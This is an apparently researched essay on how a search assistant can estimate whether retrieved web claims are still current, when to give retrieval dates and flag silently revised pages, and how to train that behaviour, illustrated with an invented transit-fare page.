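Piryani and colleagues gave six open models only the questions, and did not test the strongest commercial models. The best, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, matched the dataset's class 52% of the time after seeing a few examples, and was within one class 79% of the time. A model that shares Llama's mistakes would score well, so these figures show agreement with the labels more than knowledge of the world.

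Models had more trouble adjusting to circumstances. For each non-stationary question, the researchers gave Gemma two descriptions that called for different classes. Gemma was right 47% of the time on the first and 45% on the second, but right on both only 14.8% of the time. If the two results had been independent, it would have been right on both about 21% of the time. The lower figure suggests that Gemma often kept the same answer when the circumstances changed.

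### A simple survival estimate

A survival function turns a rate of change into the probability that something lasts at least a given time. Zhang and Choi's P(*d* ≥ *m*) is a survival function built from 13 separate probabilities. A simpler one needs only *T*, the average time that claims of this kind remain true.

Suppose a claim has the same small chance of becoming false every day, 1/*T*. It then has a chance of 1 − 1/*T* of surviving one day and (1 − 1/*T*)ᵗ of surviving *t* days. When *T* is much longer than a day, this is very close to

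*S*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/*T*).

If fares last two years on average, *T* is 730 days and the daily chance of a change is about 0.14%. The fare has a 50% chance of lasting 506 days and a 37% chance of lasting 730. With this estimate, confidence in the fare starts to fall immediately, whereas the rule of waiting for the expected duration to pass leaves it unchanged until day 730.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

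- The claim was true when the clock started. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) builds this condition into its definition of staleness, the chance that a fact is outdated now given that it was true at the starting date. If the claim was only 90% likely to be true at the start, the estimate should be multiplied by 0.9.
- The daily chance of change is constant, however long the claim has already been true.
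- *T* is right for this particular claim.
- A claim that becomes false stays false. A temporary discount would break this assumption, because the old fare returns when it ends.

The second assumption, that a claim's chance of changing doesn't depend on its age, is practical because the assistant needs only the last date on which the claim was known to be true, not the date it became true. The assumption would be badly wrong for Olympic host cities, which change on a fixed cycle.

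The best source for *T* is usually the history of the same fact. *HALO* (2025), a method for removing outdated facts from databases, estimates a fact's lifetime from the intervals between its past updates. If archived pages show that the transit operator changed its fare four times in eight years, the estimate of *T* is 730 days. With only four changes, this estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for *T* runs from about 285 to 2,680 days, so the chance that a fare survives 262 days could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.91.

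Without a history, the assistant could use a class like those in RecencyQA, but being off by one class can change the estimate a lot. If "a year" is taken as 365 days and "a few years" as 1,095, the chance that a claim is still true after 262 days is 0.49 for the first class and 0.79 for the second.

### When to start the clock

The table shows how the starting date affects the estimate for the transit page's fare of 2.90 euros, with *T* at 730 days.

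| Clock starts | Reader uses the answer | Days elapsed | Chance that the fare is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date, 3 March 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 262 | 0.70 |
| Retrieval date, 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Retrieval date, 20 November 2026 | 21 May 2027 | 182 | 0.78 |

The date from which to count a claim's age depends on whether somebody keeps the page up to date. A news article, a press release or a printed timetable saved as a PDF usually stays the same when the facts change. Retrieving it today shows only that it still exists, so the count starts when somebody wrote it or last checked the claim. In an experiment with Wikipedia copies from 2018 and 2021, Zhang and Choi counted from the year of the copy, noting that Wikipedia editors try to keep articles current, while news and web articles are generally left as they are.

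The owner of a maintained page changes the text when the facts change, so finding the fare there on 20 November is evidence that it is current on that date, even if it first appeared years ago. If the operator maintains the transit page, the fare's age therefore runs from the retrieval date. The stated date would be wrong for the 2.90 fare in any case, because the snapshot of 10 March still gave 2.60. An estimate of 0.70 would suit a page that the operator had left unchanged since March.

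The figure of 1.00 is too high for a real page, because even careful owners take time to make changes. If the operator updates its page *L* days after each fare change, the page shows the fare that applied *L* days ago. The estimate for a reader who uses the answer *t* days after retrieval then becomes

*S* = exp(−(*L* + *t*)/*T*).

The chance that the fare is current on the day of retrieval is 0.99 with a delay of a week and 0.92 with a delay of 60 days. A frozen page is the extreme case because its delay grows by one day every day.

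To find out whether a page is maintained, the assistant can check whether archived copies show new fares soon after earlier fare changes. A recent edit is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the editor checked the fare. If whoever added the October decision to the transit page did check it, they did so at most 50 days before retrieval, and the fare has at least a 0.93 chance of being current.

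If the evidence is inconclusive, the assistant can take a weighted average of the two estimates. If it had found no snapshot and thought the page 80% likely to be maintained, the result would be 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94.

If a claim comes from a stored copy or archived snapshot of a maintained page, its age is counted from the day the copy was made. For a copy made on 25 September, the estimate falls to 0.93 by 20 November.

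### How well a constant rate fits

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this formula. They collected dated histories for 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a team or leads a government, and tried to predict which had changed since a model's training data ended. They scored each fact by the chance that it had changed, 1 − exp(−*ρt*), where *ρ* is the number of past changes per year (so *T* is 1/*ρ*) and *t* is the time since the training data ended.

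The formula's AUROC was 0.709 for facts with at least one earlier change, which made up 92% of the questions. Methods based on the models' uncertainty or on signs that an answer was wrong averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. A fact's history was therefore more informative than the model's uncertainty about its answer. The formula can't rank facts with no earlier change, because *ρ* is zero for all of them and they get the same score. For example, it would imply that a long-serving chief executive with no earlier change on record had no chance of ever being replaced.

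Elbadry and colleagues did better with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, which achieved an AUROC of 0.905 on the same questions as the formula. Hossain and colleagues had much less success with a similar detector, but theirs looked for cases where a model knew the newer fact and still favoured the old one. Elbadry's probe requires access to the model's internals and has been tested only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. It also concerns what a model remembers, while the formula can be applied to a web page. Neither result shows that the probabilities are well calibrated, because AUROC measures only whether changed facts rank above unchanged ones.

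#### Older claims may be safer

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, challenges the constant rate. He tracked 11,157 pieces of text through the revisions of 107 Wikipedia articles and fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*).

Here *τ* sets the time scale and *κ* sets the shape. When *κ* is 1, the curve is the simple exponential. When *κ* is below 1, a claim becomes less likely to change as it ages, and when *κ* is above 1, it becomes more likely to change. The groups of text that Karhade fitted had *κ* values between 0.17 and 0.35, so text that had survived a long time was likely to keep surviving. In simulated medical records, chemotherapy drugs were the one exception, with a value of 1.48, because patients receive them on a fixed schedule that ends.

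The shape can make a large difference. If the average lifetime is still 730 days but *κ* is 0.5, the chance that a new fare survives 262 days drops from 0.70 to 0.43, because many fares would change soon after their introduction and a few would last for many years.

Karhade's result may not apply to individual facts. A group that mixes stable and unstable claims shows the same pattern even if each claim has a constant rate, because the unstable ones disappear first. He also measured when editors replaced a passage with a sufficiently different one, which they often do when the facts haven't changed. The opening sentences of articles had a median life of only 43 days.

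His evidence against using one rate for everything is more convincing, though it comes from simulated data. When he ranked facts partly by age with a single rate, the ranking score fell from 0.274 to 0.015 because permanent facts were ranked lower for being old. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact raised the score to 0.260, about the same as ignoring age. Systems that use a single rate are easy to find in practice. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a search system in which a document's recency score halves every 14 days by default. After 262 days, the recency score for a fare that is probably still valid would be about two millionths of its original value.

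#### Page changes are a poor substitute

Measuring how often pages change is easier than measuring how often facts do. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, wanted to know how long a search system could reuse a stored answer. They ran searches for thousands of questions, fetched the resulting pages, and fetched them again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days. They then fitted the exponential formula, measuring time from retrieval.

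| Kind of question | Time until half have changed |
|---|---|
| Timeless, such as historical facts | 22 days |
| Slow, such as company policies | 16 days |
| Medium, such as financial news | 15 hours |
| Fast, such as live scores and prices | 3 hours |

The 22-day half-life is far too short for historical facts because the researchers counted any difference in a page's main text, including new banners and view counters. A small language model classified only 34.3% of 396 of these changes as affecting the answer. Even if that share applied to timeless questions, their half-life would be only about 64 days, so these figures can't serve as estimates of *T* for claims.

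Mansoor and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict page changes. It is one of the few such systems with a published calibration score, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140. Only 10.9% of its training examples were changes, so predicting an 11% chance of change for every page would probably have produced a lower ECE, but it would not have helped choose which pages to fetch again.

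### Scheduled changes

A constant rate is wrong when a change has a known date. Suppose the transit page lists a fare rise to 3.10 euros on 1 January 2027. The formula gives the current fare a 0.94 chance of lasting until then, 42 days after retrieval, and a 0.78 chance of still being correct on 21 May. But the fare will almost certainly last until 31 December and be out of date by May. The assistant should use the announced date and keep the formula for unannounced changes. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested could follow an explicit end date almost perfectly.

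*STALE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise outdated memories, includes a prompt that handles such cases in order. If a text gives a duration, such as "for 6 weeks", the model calculates the exact end date. If the text describes a temporary condition, the model estimates a limit from common sense. If the condition is more or less permanent, the model gives a date far in the future. Each answer is meant to be the latest plausible date, so using it as *T* would make an assistant overconfident.

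An announcement also creates a claim that becomes true later. "A ticket costs 3.10 euros" is false in November and true in January. The survival formula can't represent this, because the probability it gives can only fall. *Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) uses curves that can rise before they fall. Students drew one for each of 1,778 invented sentences and short passages. The curves are probability densities with a total area of 1, so an assistant would need to rescale them before using their height as the chance that a claim is true on a particular day.

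A single page can need several of these treatments. In *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024), a third of the sampled statements contained at least two pieces of information that were valid for different lengths of time. The transit page's fare may change in January, but its report of the October decision will remain true. The assistant should therefore make a separate estimate for each claim. An answer that depends on several claims can't be more certain than the least certain of them, and *Chronofy* (2026) applies this limit to a model's stated confidence. The chance that all the claims are true is often lower than this limit. For example, two independent claims that each have a 0.78 chance of being true have a 0.61 chance of both being true.

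### Breaking news

The rate at which facts change varies during a crisis. The number of people missing after an earthquake may be revised every hour for a week and then hardly at all. RecencyQA classes questions about such facts as non-stationary. Using the average rate of change from quiet years gives far too high an estimate of the probability that a claim from the first days is still true.

The formula can be extended by adding up the risk from each period. If a fare spends *t*₁ days under conditions where the average lifetime is *T*₁ and then *t*₂ days under conditions where it is *T*₂,

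*S* = exp(−(*t*₁/*T*₁ + *t*₂/*T*₂)).

Suppose the operator has a budget crisis the day after retrieval, and for 30 days fares change at a rate that would give them an average life of 60 days. The estimate for 21 May, 182 days after retrieval, then falls from 0.78 to 0.49. The assistant can make this correction only if it knows about the crisis, which happened too late to appear on the page it retrieved in November. Gemma's results suggest that some models would fail to adjust even if they had this information.

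Breaking news also makes errors occur together. If a city makes public transport free, every stored fare for that city becomes wrong on the same day. An assistant could be well calibrated over several years and still give wrong answers to almost everyone who asks about fares that week. When there are signs of a fast-moving event, a new search is safer than any estimate based on a page's age.

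## What the answer should say about dates and revisions

After checking a page's dates, a search assistant has to decide how much to tell the reader. Scholars have faced the same decision with web references for decades, and they have settled it in several ways in their citation styles.

### What citation styles require

APA style, the citation rules of the American Psychological Association, once required a retrieval date for every web page. According to a guide from UTHSC, a health sciences university in Tennessee, the date indicated that the page had the cited content when the author viewed it. In 2010 the association limited the requirement to sources that may change, such as wikis. According to Royal Roads University, the current edition calls for a retrieval date if a work is likely to change and has no archived version, because readers may find a different version from the one the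 author used. Wikipedia articles don't need one, according to Tilburg University's *Retrieval dates in references to online sources*, because authors can link permanently to the version they read.

A retrieval date warns readers that a page may have changed since the author read it. It is of little use beside a journal article, whose text should stay the same, and if every reference had one, readers couldn't tell which sources were unstable. But authors can't always tell either. For that reason a Dutch working group on APA style recommends the date for nearly all online sources, according to auteursrechten.nl's *When is 'Retrieved …, from …' used?*

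Other citation rules differ on when a retrieval date is needed. The table draws on Scribbr's *MLA Date Format* for Modern Language Association style, Coast Mountain College's *Chicago Style*, and a copy of Wikipedia's documentation hosted by Climate Change AI. For the international standard ISO 690, it uses Fázik (2026), *Nové pravidlá citovania podľa ISO 690 z roku 2021*, an article in a Slovak library journal.

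| Rules | When to give an access date |
|---|---|
| APA | The work is likely to change and has no archived version |
| Dutch working group on APA | Any online source, except publications with a DOI (a permanent identifier) or from databases such as Nexis Uni |
| MLA | The source has no publication date, is continually updated, or may have disappeared |
| Chicago | The source gives no date of publication or revision |
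| ISO 690 | Mainly for sources that change, such as wikis, databases and social media |
| Wikipedia | Online sources with no publication date, but not published papers, books or dated news articles |

The Chicago rule fails on the invented transit page. Because the page gives a date, 3 March 2026, a writer following the rule would omit the access date, and the reference would contain only the misleading date. The rules that depend on whether a source is likely to change work better here, but they miss silent changes to sources that are supposed to be stable, such as the journal articles that Aquarius and colleagues listed. An assistant's software can record retrieval dates with almost no effort, so it should record one for every source, even if the answer displays only some of the dates.

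In APA style, writers should also never use a page's "last reviewed" date, and should use a "last updated" date only if it applies to the content they are citing, according to TMC Library. An assistant should be equally cautious with an "Updated" label.

Of these styles, Chicago has the closest thing to a flag, a rule for pages that change after an author has used them. Purdue OWL's *Web Sources* advises adding a note if the site later alters or removes the information, with the words "as of" and a date if possible. The author has to notice the change, which few would do after publication, but an assistant can check for changes before it answers.

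### What an access date proves

An access date is the author's word that a page had certain content on a certain day. *Is the word "accessed" optional?* (EE, 2026), a reply from the publishers of a citation guide, calls the date a reference point in case the site disappears or the link stops working. A reader can use the date to look for an archived copy from around that time. If no archive has one, the reader can't check the author's account.

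A link to a snapshot lets the reader see the old text. Fázik notes that when a page keeps changing, an archived copy may be the only way to verify what it contained at a given time. The foreword to ISO's draft standard *Information and documentation* (2020) advises readers to consult a web archive if a linked page has vanished or seems to have changed significantly.

References to snapshots need two dates. In one of Fázik's examples, an archive copied the BBC's weather page on 3 January 2018, and the author viewed that copy on 28 February 2023. Only the first date tells readers when the text was captured. An assistant that reads the transit page's snapshot in November should therefore give 10 March as the retrieval date.

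A snapshot is only as trustworthy as the archive that keeps it. In February 2026 the English Wikipedia decided to remove its almost 700,000 links to archive.today. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that the archive's operator had replaced an alias with a blogger's name in some stored pages during a dispute with that blogger. One editor reasonably objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances, but even if such tampering is rare, a reader can't tell whether a particular snapshot has been altered. If a claim of silent revision could damage a publisher, the assistant should look for a matching copy in a second archive.

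### What assistants tell readers now

Search tools mostly leave dates out of their citations (see the first section), so the reader usually learns a page's age only if the model states it or the developer adds it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest audit of the resulting answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of the answers, such as when a cited page didn't support the claim, and accuracy was in 20%. According to the EBU's press release (2025), the accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information, so outdated information alone must account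 for less than 20%.

Assistants did badly on questions about changing facts. 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake question was also harder because early death tolls are uncertain even on the day they appear.

The audit's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), describes individual errors, and a date would have helped with only some of them:

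- Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately cited a 2023 news story, but Sweden joined in 2024. Giving the story's date would have warned the reader.
- ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, although the source it cited had the correct information. A date beside that citation would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.
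- In June 2025 Copilot said that two astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February". They were already back. The model had only to compare the date in its source with the date of the question.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's account of its own results, reports that an assistant identified Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office.

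The audit's percentages are poor estimates for current assistants. The models it tested are more than a year old, and in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The questions also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The types of error are more likely to persist, since Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models with live search still made errors after retrieving the right pages.

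Under the toolkit, assistants should keep facts up to date and convey how certain a statement is. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how an assistant should answer when one source has an old figure and another has a new one.

### Expected answers when sources conflict

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) proposed that the right form of answer depends on how the search results for a question differ. They collected 458 questions with an average of nine search results each, and experts labelled the kind of difference for each question.

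| How the search results differ | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| They agree | A direct answer, with no added doubt |
| They answer different parts or senses of the question | One answer that combines them |
| They report conflicting opinions or research findings | A neutral summary of the disagreement |
| Some are outdated | The newest information, with an optional mention of the older sources |
| Some are false | The correct information, ignoring the false sources |

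One question was how many people had visited the International Space Station. A poor answer gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260, as if the sources disagreed. A good answer gave 279 as of March 2024, then mentioned 258 as an older figure and included its date to explain why the numbers differed.

With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers took the expected form 59% to 68% of the time. On questions with a single correct answer, the responses included that answer 87% to 92% of the time, so they often contained the right fact but not in the expected form. Telling the models which kind of conflict they faced improved the form by 24 percentage points on average, while having them identify it first improved the form by 9 points. A language model graded the form of the answers, and its grades matched human judgement on 89% of a sample of 100.

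The gains were smaller for outdated and false sources, which the researchers reported together. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning scored 74% on these with an ordinary prompt and 80% when told what kind of conflict the sources contained. A common mistake was expressing doubt or listing several answers when one was clearly current. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The rule needs one change for silent revisions. Cattan and colleagues make it optional to mention the older source, which is reasonable when that source is a separate, old page. But on the transit page, the operator replaced the old fare with the new one at the same address and left the date unchanged. A reader who follows the link will see "Published 3 March 2026" above a fare that the operator didn't list in March, so the answer should usually explain the mismatch.

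### When to flag

A flag helps if the page has changed in a way that matters to the reader, and it does harm if the page hasn't. Let *p* be the probability of a material silent revision, *b* the benefit of a correct flag and *c* the cost of a false one. Leaving the flag out counts as zero. The expected value of including it is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is positive when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

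If the benefit of a correct flag is three times the harm of a false one, then *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and the threshold is 0.25. The values depend on what the reader will do with the answer, as these invented examples show.

| Reader | *b* | *c* | Flag when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger who wants to know today's fare | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A typical reader with an unknown purpose | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
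| An employer refunding tickets bought in March | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |

A false flag wastes the reader's time and damages the publisher, sometimes considerably. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, even though the source hadn't made them.

The base rate alone would almost never justify a flag. The earlier estimate was that 3% to 6% of news articles change materially without an explanation, so *b* would have to be about 16 to 32 times *c*. A general warning that web pages sometimes change is therefore not worth adding to every answer, and the assistant needs evidence about a particular page before flagging it.

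The threshold also determines how strong that evidence must be. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. To go from 5% to 25%, the assistant needs evidence at least 19/3, or about 6.3, times as likely on a revised page as on an unrevised one. Suppose a mention of a later event elsewhere on the page is eight times as likely if the fare has changed. Finding one raises the probability from 5% to about 30%, just enough for a flag. A snapshot with a different fare for the same ticket raises it to nearly 100%.

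A flag at 30% has to be worded more cautiously than one at nearly 100%, because at 30% the fare has probably not changed. The same formula can set the wording. Let *b* now be the extra benefit of saying that the fare changed rather than that it may have, and *c* the extra harm if that is wrong. A wrong accusation is much worse than a wrong "may have", so *b* = 1 and *c* = 9 would be reasonable, which gives a threshold of 0.90. This fits the earlier proposal to require stronger evidence for the verdict "silently revised" than for "cannot tell".

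The probability *p* concerns only whether the page has changed. The survival estimate from the previous section covers whether the fare is still right. If that estimate is low, the answer should include a warning about the fare's age, even if nobody has revised the page.

### What counts as material

A revision is material if learning about it would change what the reader concludes from the answer or its citation. The toolkit similarly describes significant problems as those that could materially mislead the user.

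One way to apply the test is to answer the question from the old text and then from the new. The revision is material if the two answers differ in a number, a name, a condition, or a yes or no. The result depends on the question. When the Department of Veterans Affairs renamed a column from "gender" to "sex", the change was material to a researcher who wanted to analyse that column, but not to somebody asking when the agency first published the file.

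Even a small change can be material. A 5-cent fare increase hardly matters to one passenger, but it costs an employer who buys 10,000 tickets an extra 500 euros. If the assistant doesn't know why the user is asking, it should treat any change in the requested figure as material and not mention changes to the rest of the page.

### Answers about the transit fare

On 20 November 2026 a user asks what a ticket costs. The live page gives 2.90 euros under the date 3 March, and the snapshot of 10 March gives 2.60. A poor answer repeats the page's own date:

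> A ticket costs 2.90 euros (operator's fare page, 3 March 2026).

The fare is right, but the date is misleading. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and report everything it found:

> The fare appears to be 2.90 euros, up from 2.60, but I can't guarantee this. The operator's page, retrieved on 20 November 2026, has been changed without notice since a snapshot of 10 March. The page's stated date and the modification date in its code are both 3 March 2026, but its sitemap date is 19 November 2026. The fare may have changed more than once between March and November and may change again. The operator can confirm the current fare.

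Most of this is accurate, but the reader has to read five dates, including the useless sitemap date, to find the fare. The answer also casts doubt on a fare the assistant has just read on the operator's own page. "Quietly altered" suggests that the operator wanted to hide something.

A good answer gives the fare first, then the mismatch:

> A ticket costs 2.90 euros, according to the operator's fare page on 20 November 2026. The page is dated 3 March, but an archived copy from 10 March lists 2.60 euros. I found no note on the page about the change.

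The reader can check every part of this using the links to both copies. The answer doesn't include a reason for the wrong date, because the assistant has no information about it. The operator may have announced the new fare on posters and in a press release, and its publishing software may have left the old date in place. Words such as "quietly", "hid" and "without telling passengers" would add a claim about the operator's conduct that a change to one page doesn't support.

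If there is no snapshot, the verdict is "cannot tell". The October decision still shows that the page is newer than its date:

> A ticket costs 2.90 euros, according to the operator's fare page on 20 November 2026. The page is dated 3 March but mentions a decision from October, so someone has edited it since. I found no older copy that would show whether the fare changed.

If the page had not mentioned the October decision either, the first sentence would be enough. The assistant still couldn't rule out a revision, but that is true of most web pages, and the probability of one would be well below the threshold.

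The missing snapshot matters much more if the user asks what a ticket cost in March. The assistant then has no good evidence for an answer and should admit it:

> I couldn't confirm the March fare. The operator's page is dated 3 March 2026 and listed 2.90 euros on 20 November, but I found no copy from March.

All of these answers assume that the fetch tool retrieved the live page rather than a stored copy. If it might have returned a stored copy without giving the copy's date, "on 20 November 2026" should become "in a stored copy of unknown date".

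### Objections

Dates can clutter an answer. An assistant that cites eight pages with two dates each adds 16 dates to a reply that may be only a paragraph long. *General principles for online material*, part of an Australian style guide, makes a similar complaint about web addresses in printed reference lists. It also says an access date isn't needed to prove that a link works, because editors check links before publication, though it acknowledges that a page's content may change after the author has read it. Putting retrieval dates in the citations removes most of the clutter and still lets readers look them up. The sentence itself needs a date only when the claim is likely to change, such as the price of a fare.

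Readers may also learn to ignore warnings, as many people do with cookie notices, which would weaken the case for flags. If only one reader in three reads them, *b* falls from 3 to 1 and, with *c* still at 1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.50. But this is mainly an argument against frequent and vague warnings. "This information may be out of date" could appear under any answer, so readers have little reason to stop at it. "An archived copy from 10 March lists 2.60 euros" gives a fact about the ticket they asked about. Whether readers are more likely to read specific flags would have to be tested.

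The most serious objection is that a retrieval date can make an answer seem more authoritative than it is. "As of 20 November 2026, a ticket costs 2.90 euros" sounds as if somebody verified the fare that day, when the assistant only read a page. Many readers are inclined to believe such answers. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

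Careful wording can keep some readers from mistaking a recent retrieval date for a sign of quality. "According to the operator's fare page on 20 November" attaches the date to the page and leaves open whether the page was right. For a page that nobody maintains, the answer should give the date of the text, as in "a 2023 press release", and leave the retrieval date to the citation. Some readers will still make the mistake, but without retrieval dates they would have only the page's own date to go by.

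### Dates from software and dates from the model

The assistant's software can copy the retrieval date from the fetch tool's log into the citation, or the model can write the date in the answer.

| | Added by software | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the date comes from | The fetch log | Text in the model's input, or a guess |
| Most likely error | Giving the time of the tool call for a stored copy | Giving another date, such as today's or the page's own |
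| Can explain a mismatch | Only with a fixed phrase | Yes |
| Effect on the model's reading | None, if the software adds the date afterwards | The date has to be in the input, which lowered accuracy in some open models |

Software is the better choice for supplying the date itself. It can't misremember a date, and its errors are systematic, so a developer can find and correct them. If the log contains only the time of the call and the tool uses stored copies, the software should print "retrieved on or before 20 November 2026".

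The model is better at writing the flag, because that requires judging whether two passages make different claims about the same thing. The two methods can be combined:

1. For each page, the fetch tool stores the text and the time at which the copy left the live web, or "unknown".
2. The model writes its answer and marks which page supports each claim, without writing any retrieval dates.
3. The software adds the retrieval date to each citation. For a snapshot, it uses the time of capture.
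4. If a check of the page suggests a material revision, the model receives both passages with their dates and writes a flag.
5. The software compares every date in the flag with the log and rejects the flag if one doesn't match.

This proposal's effect on accuracy is unknown. The fourth step puts dates back into the model's input, but only after the model has answered the question and only for the few pages that need a flag.

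A date from a log is also weaker evidence than one recorded by a careful person. Wikipedia's documentation defines an access date as the day someone confirmed that the link worked and the page supported the text. A fetch log shows only that the software downloaded the page. In the example of the pope, a log would have given a correct retrieval date for a source that contradicted the answer. The software should therefore label its date "retrieved", and use "checked" only if a separate step has compared the claim with the page.

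## Training the behaviour

No published study appears to have trained a search assistant to report retrieval dates and flag silent revisions. The closest experiments trained models to use several sources well, search for the law of the right year, and answer from altered versions of Wikipedia. The training examples and reward proposed below borrow from those experiments but are untested.

### One page in four versions

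A developer who wants to teach a model to spot silent revisions needs pages with a known history. A wiki or web archive can supply two dated copies of a page, from before and after a claim changed. The developer can use these to build four versions of the live page.

| Version | Text | Stated date | Note about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Old | Original | No |
| Revised with notice | New | Original | Yes |
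| Silently revised | New | Original | No |
| Re-dated | Old | Newer | No |

Wikipedia is the easiest source because it keeps every version of a page with the time of each edit. Oh and colleagues took their questions from DynaQuest, a dataset that gives the expected answer to each question on different dates. A training set could also start from DynaQuest.

Official corrections are another source of training examples. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes how the European Union publishes corrections to its laws. The original publication stays unchanged, a separate notice gives the corrected wording, and a consolidated text includes the correction. The developer can therefore turn a disclosed correction into a silent revision by keeping the old and new texts and deleting the notice.

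*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) includes a prompt that could help find revised pages that have no archived copy. A model is given a claim, the source's declared date and some search results, and estimates the earliest date on which the claim could have been public knowledge. If that is later than the declared date, somebody has probably revised the page. The model can be wrong, so a person should check the resulting labels before anyone trains on them.

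### The transit page as a training example

Suppose the fare rose from 2.60 to 2.90 euros on 1 October 2026. On 20 November the assistant receives three sources: the operator's live page in one of the four versions, the snapshot of 10 March with the old fare, and a newspaper report of 12 October that gives only the new fare. The developer has removed the live page's mention of an October decision, so the model has to compare the page with the snapshot. The user asks what a ticket costs now.

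| Version of the live page | Fare and stated date | Correct answer | Correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.60, "Published 3 March 2026" | 2.90, from the newspaper | None |
| Revised with notice | 2.90, "Published 3 March 2026", with a note about the change | 2.90, from the operator | None |
| Silently revised | 2.90, "Published 3 March 2026" | 2.90, from the operator | The copy of 10 March gives 2.60, and the page has no note |
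| Re-dated | 2.60, "Updated 15 November 2026" | 2.90, from the newspaper | The text is the same as in the copy of 10 March |

The fetch log supplies the correct retrieval dates. The live page came from the web on 20 November and the snapshot on 10 March. The newspaper report came from a stored copy made on 18 November. A model that writes today's date beside every source therefore gets two of the three wrong.

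The developer also asks what a ticket cost in March, and the correct answer is always 2.60. The next table shows how well some simple shortcuts would do.

| Shortcut | What it decides | Versions it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Use the source with the newest stated date | Fare in November | 3 of 4 |
| Use the source with the newest stated date | Fare in March | 1 of 4 |
| Use the operator's live page | Fare in November | 2 of 4 |
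| Always warn | Flag | 2 of 4 |
| Never warn | Flag | 2 of 4 |
| Warn if the stated date is months old | Flag | 1 of 4 |
| Warn if the fare differs from the snapshot | Flag | 2 of 4 |

The "newest wins" rule fails on the re-dated page and on questions about the past. The "always warn" rule fails because half the versions need no flag. To get all four flags right, the model has to compare the texts, read the stated date and look for a note.

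A model can still get the November fare right just by relying on the newspaper, so other sets of examples need a newspaper report that is outdated or wrong.

#### Traces of editing

A model can also learn to recognise the developer's edits instead of the revision. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* when they planted documents among real search results. The planted documents were short, with tidy dates and no leftover website code. A simple rule based on these three features found 90.5% of them with no false alarms. After the researchers matched the style of each planted document to its neighbours, the rule found none.

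A model could also have guessed some answers from tone. About 81% of the early examples of badly resolved conflicts used emphatic language, so a model could have learned to penalise emphasis. The researchers rewrote those examples in a neutral tone.

The safest approach for the fare page is to run all four versions, including the unchanged one, through the same editing program. The date should keep the website's own format, and notes about changes should vary in wording and position.

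### Learning from examples and from preferences

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on complete examples and makes the answers in them more likely. It is the natural way to teach the form of a good answer, which gives the fare first and then a flag with both dates.

Small models can struggle with the form of a citation. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, put a citation marker in only 12 of 256 answers. Its written reasoning included an intention to cite in 74 cases, but only 8 of those answers contained a marker.

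Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make up retrieval dates if the example answers contain dates that were missing from its input. Every date in an example answer should therefore appear in the input, and some examples should have "unknown" as the correct date.

Preference training gives the model two answers to the same question and moves it towards the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a question *x* with a better answer *y*₁ and a worse answer *y*₂, it minimises this loss, which *Stable-RAG* (2026) uses to train models that answer from search results:

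*L* = −log σ(*β* log [π(*y*₁|*x*)/π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*₂|*x*)/π₀(*y*₂|*x*)]).

π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference copy. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the method separates the two answers. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

The formula doesn't specify why one answer is better, so the model may learn an irrelevant difference such as length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) addresses this problem in teaching models new facts. Some of the "worse" answers in its data were correct and differed only in style. The method reverses the preference in such pairs and weights the data so that differences of style cancel out. In one test, the trained model was 98.2% accurate and gave the old or the new fact depending on the period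 in the question.

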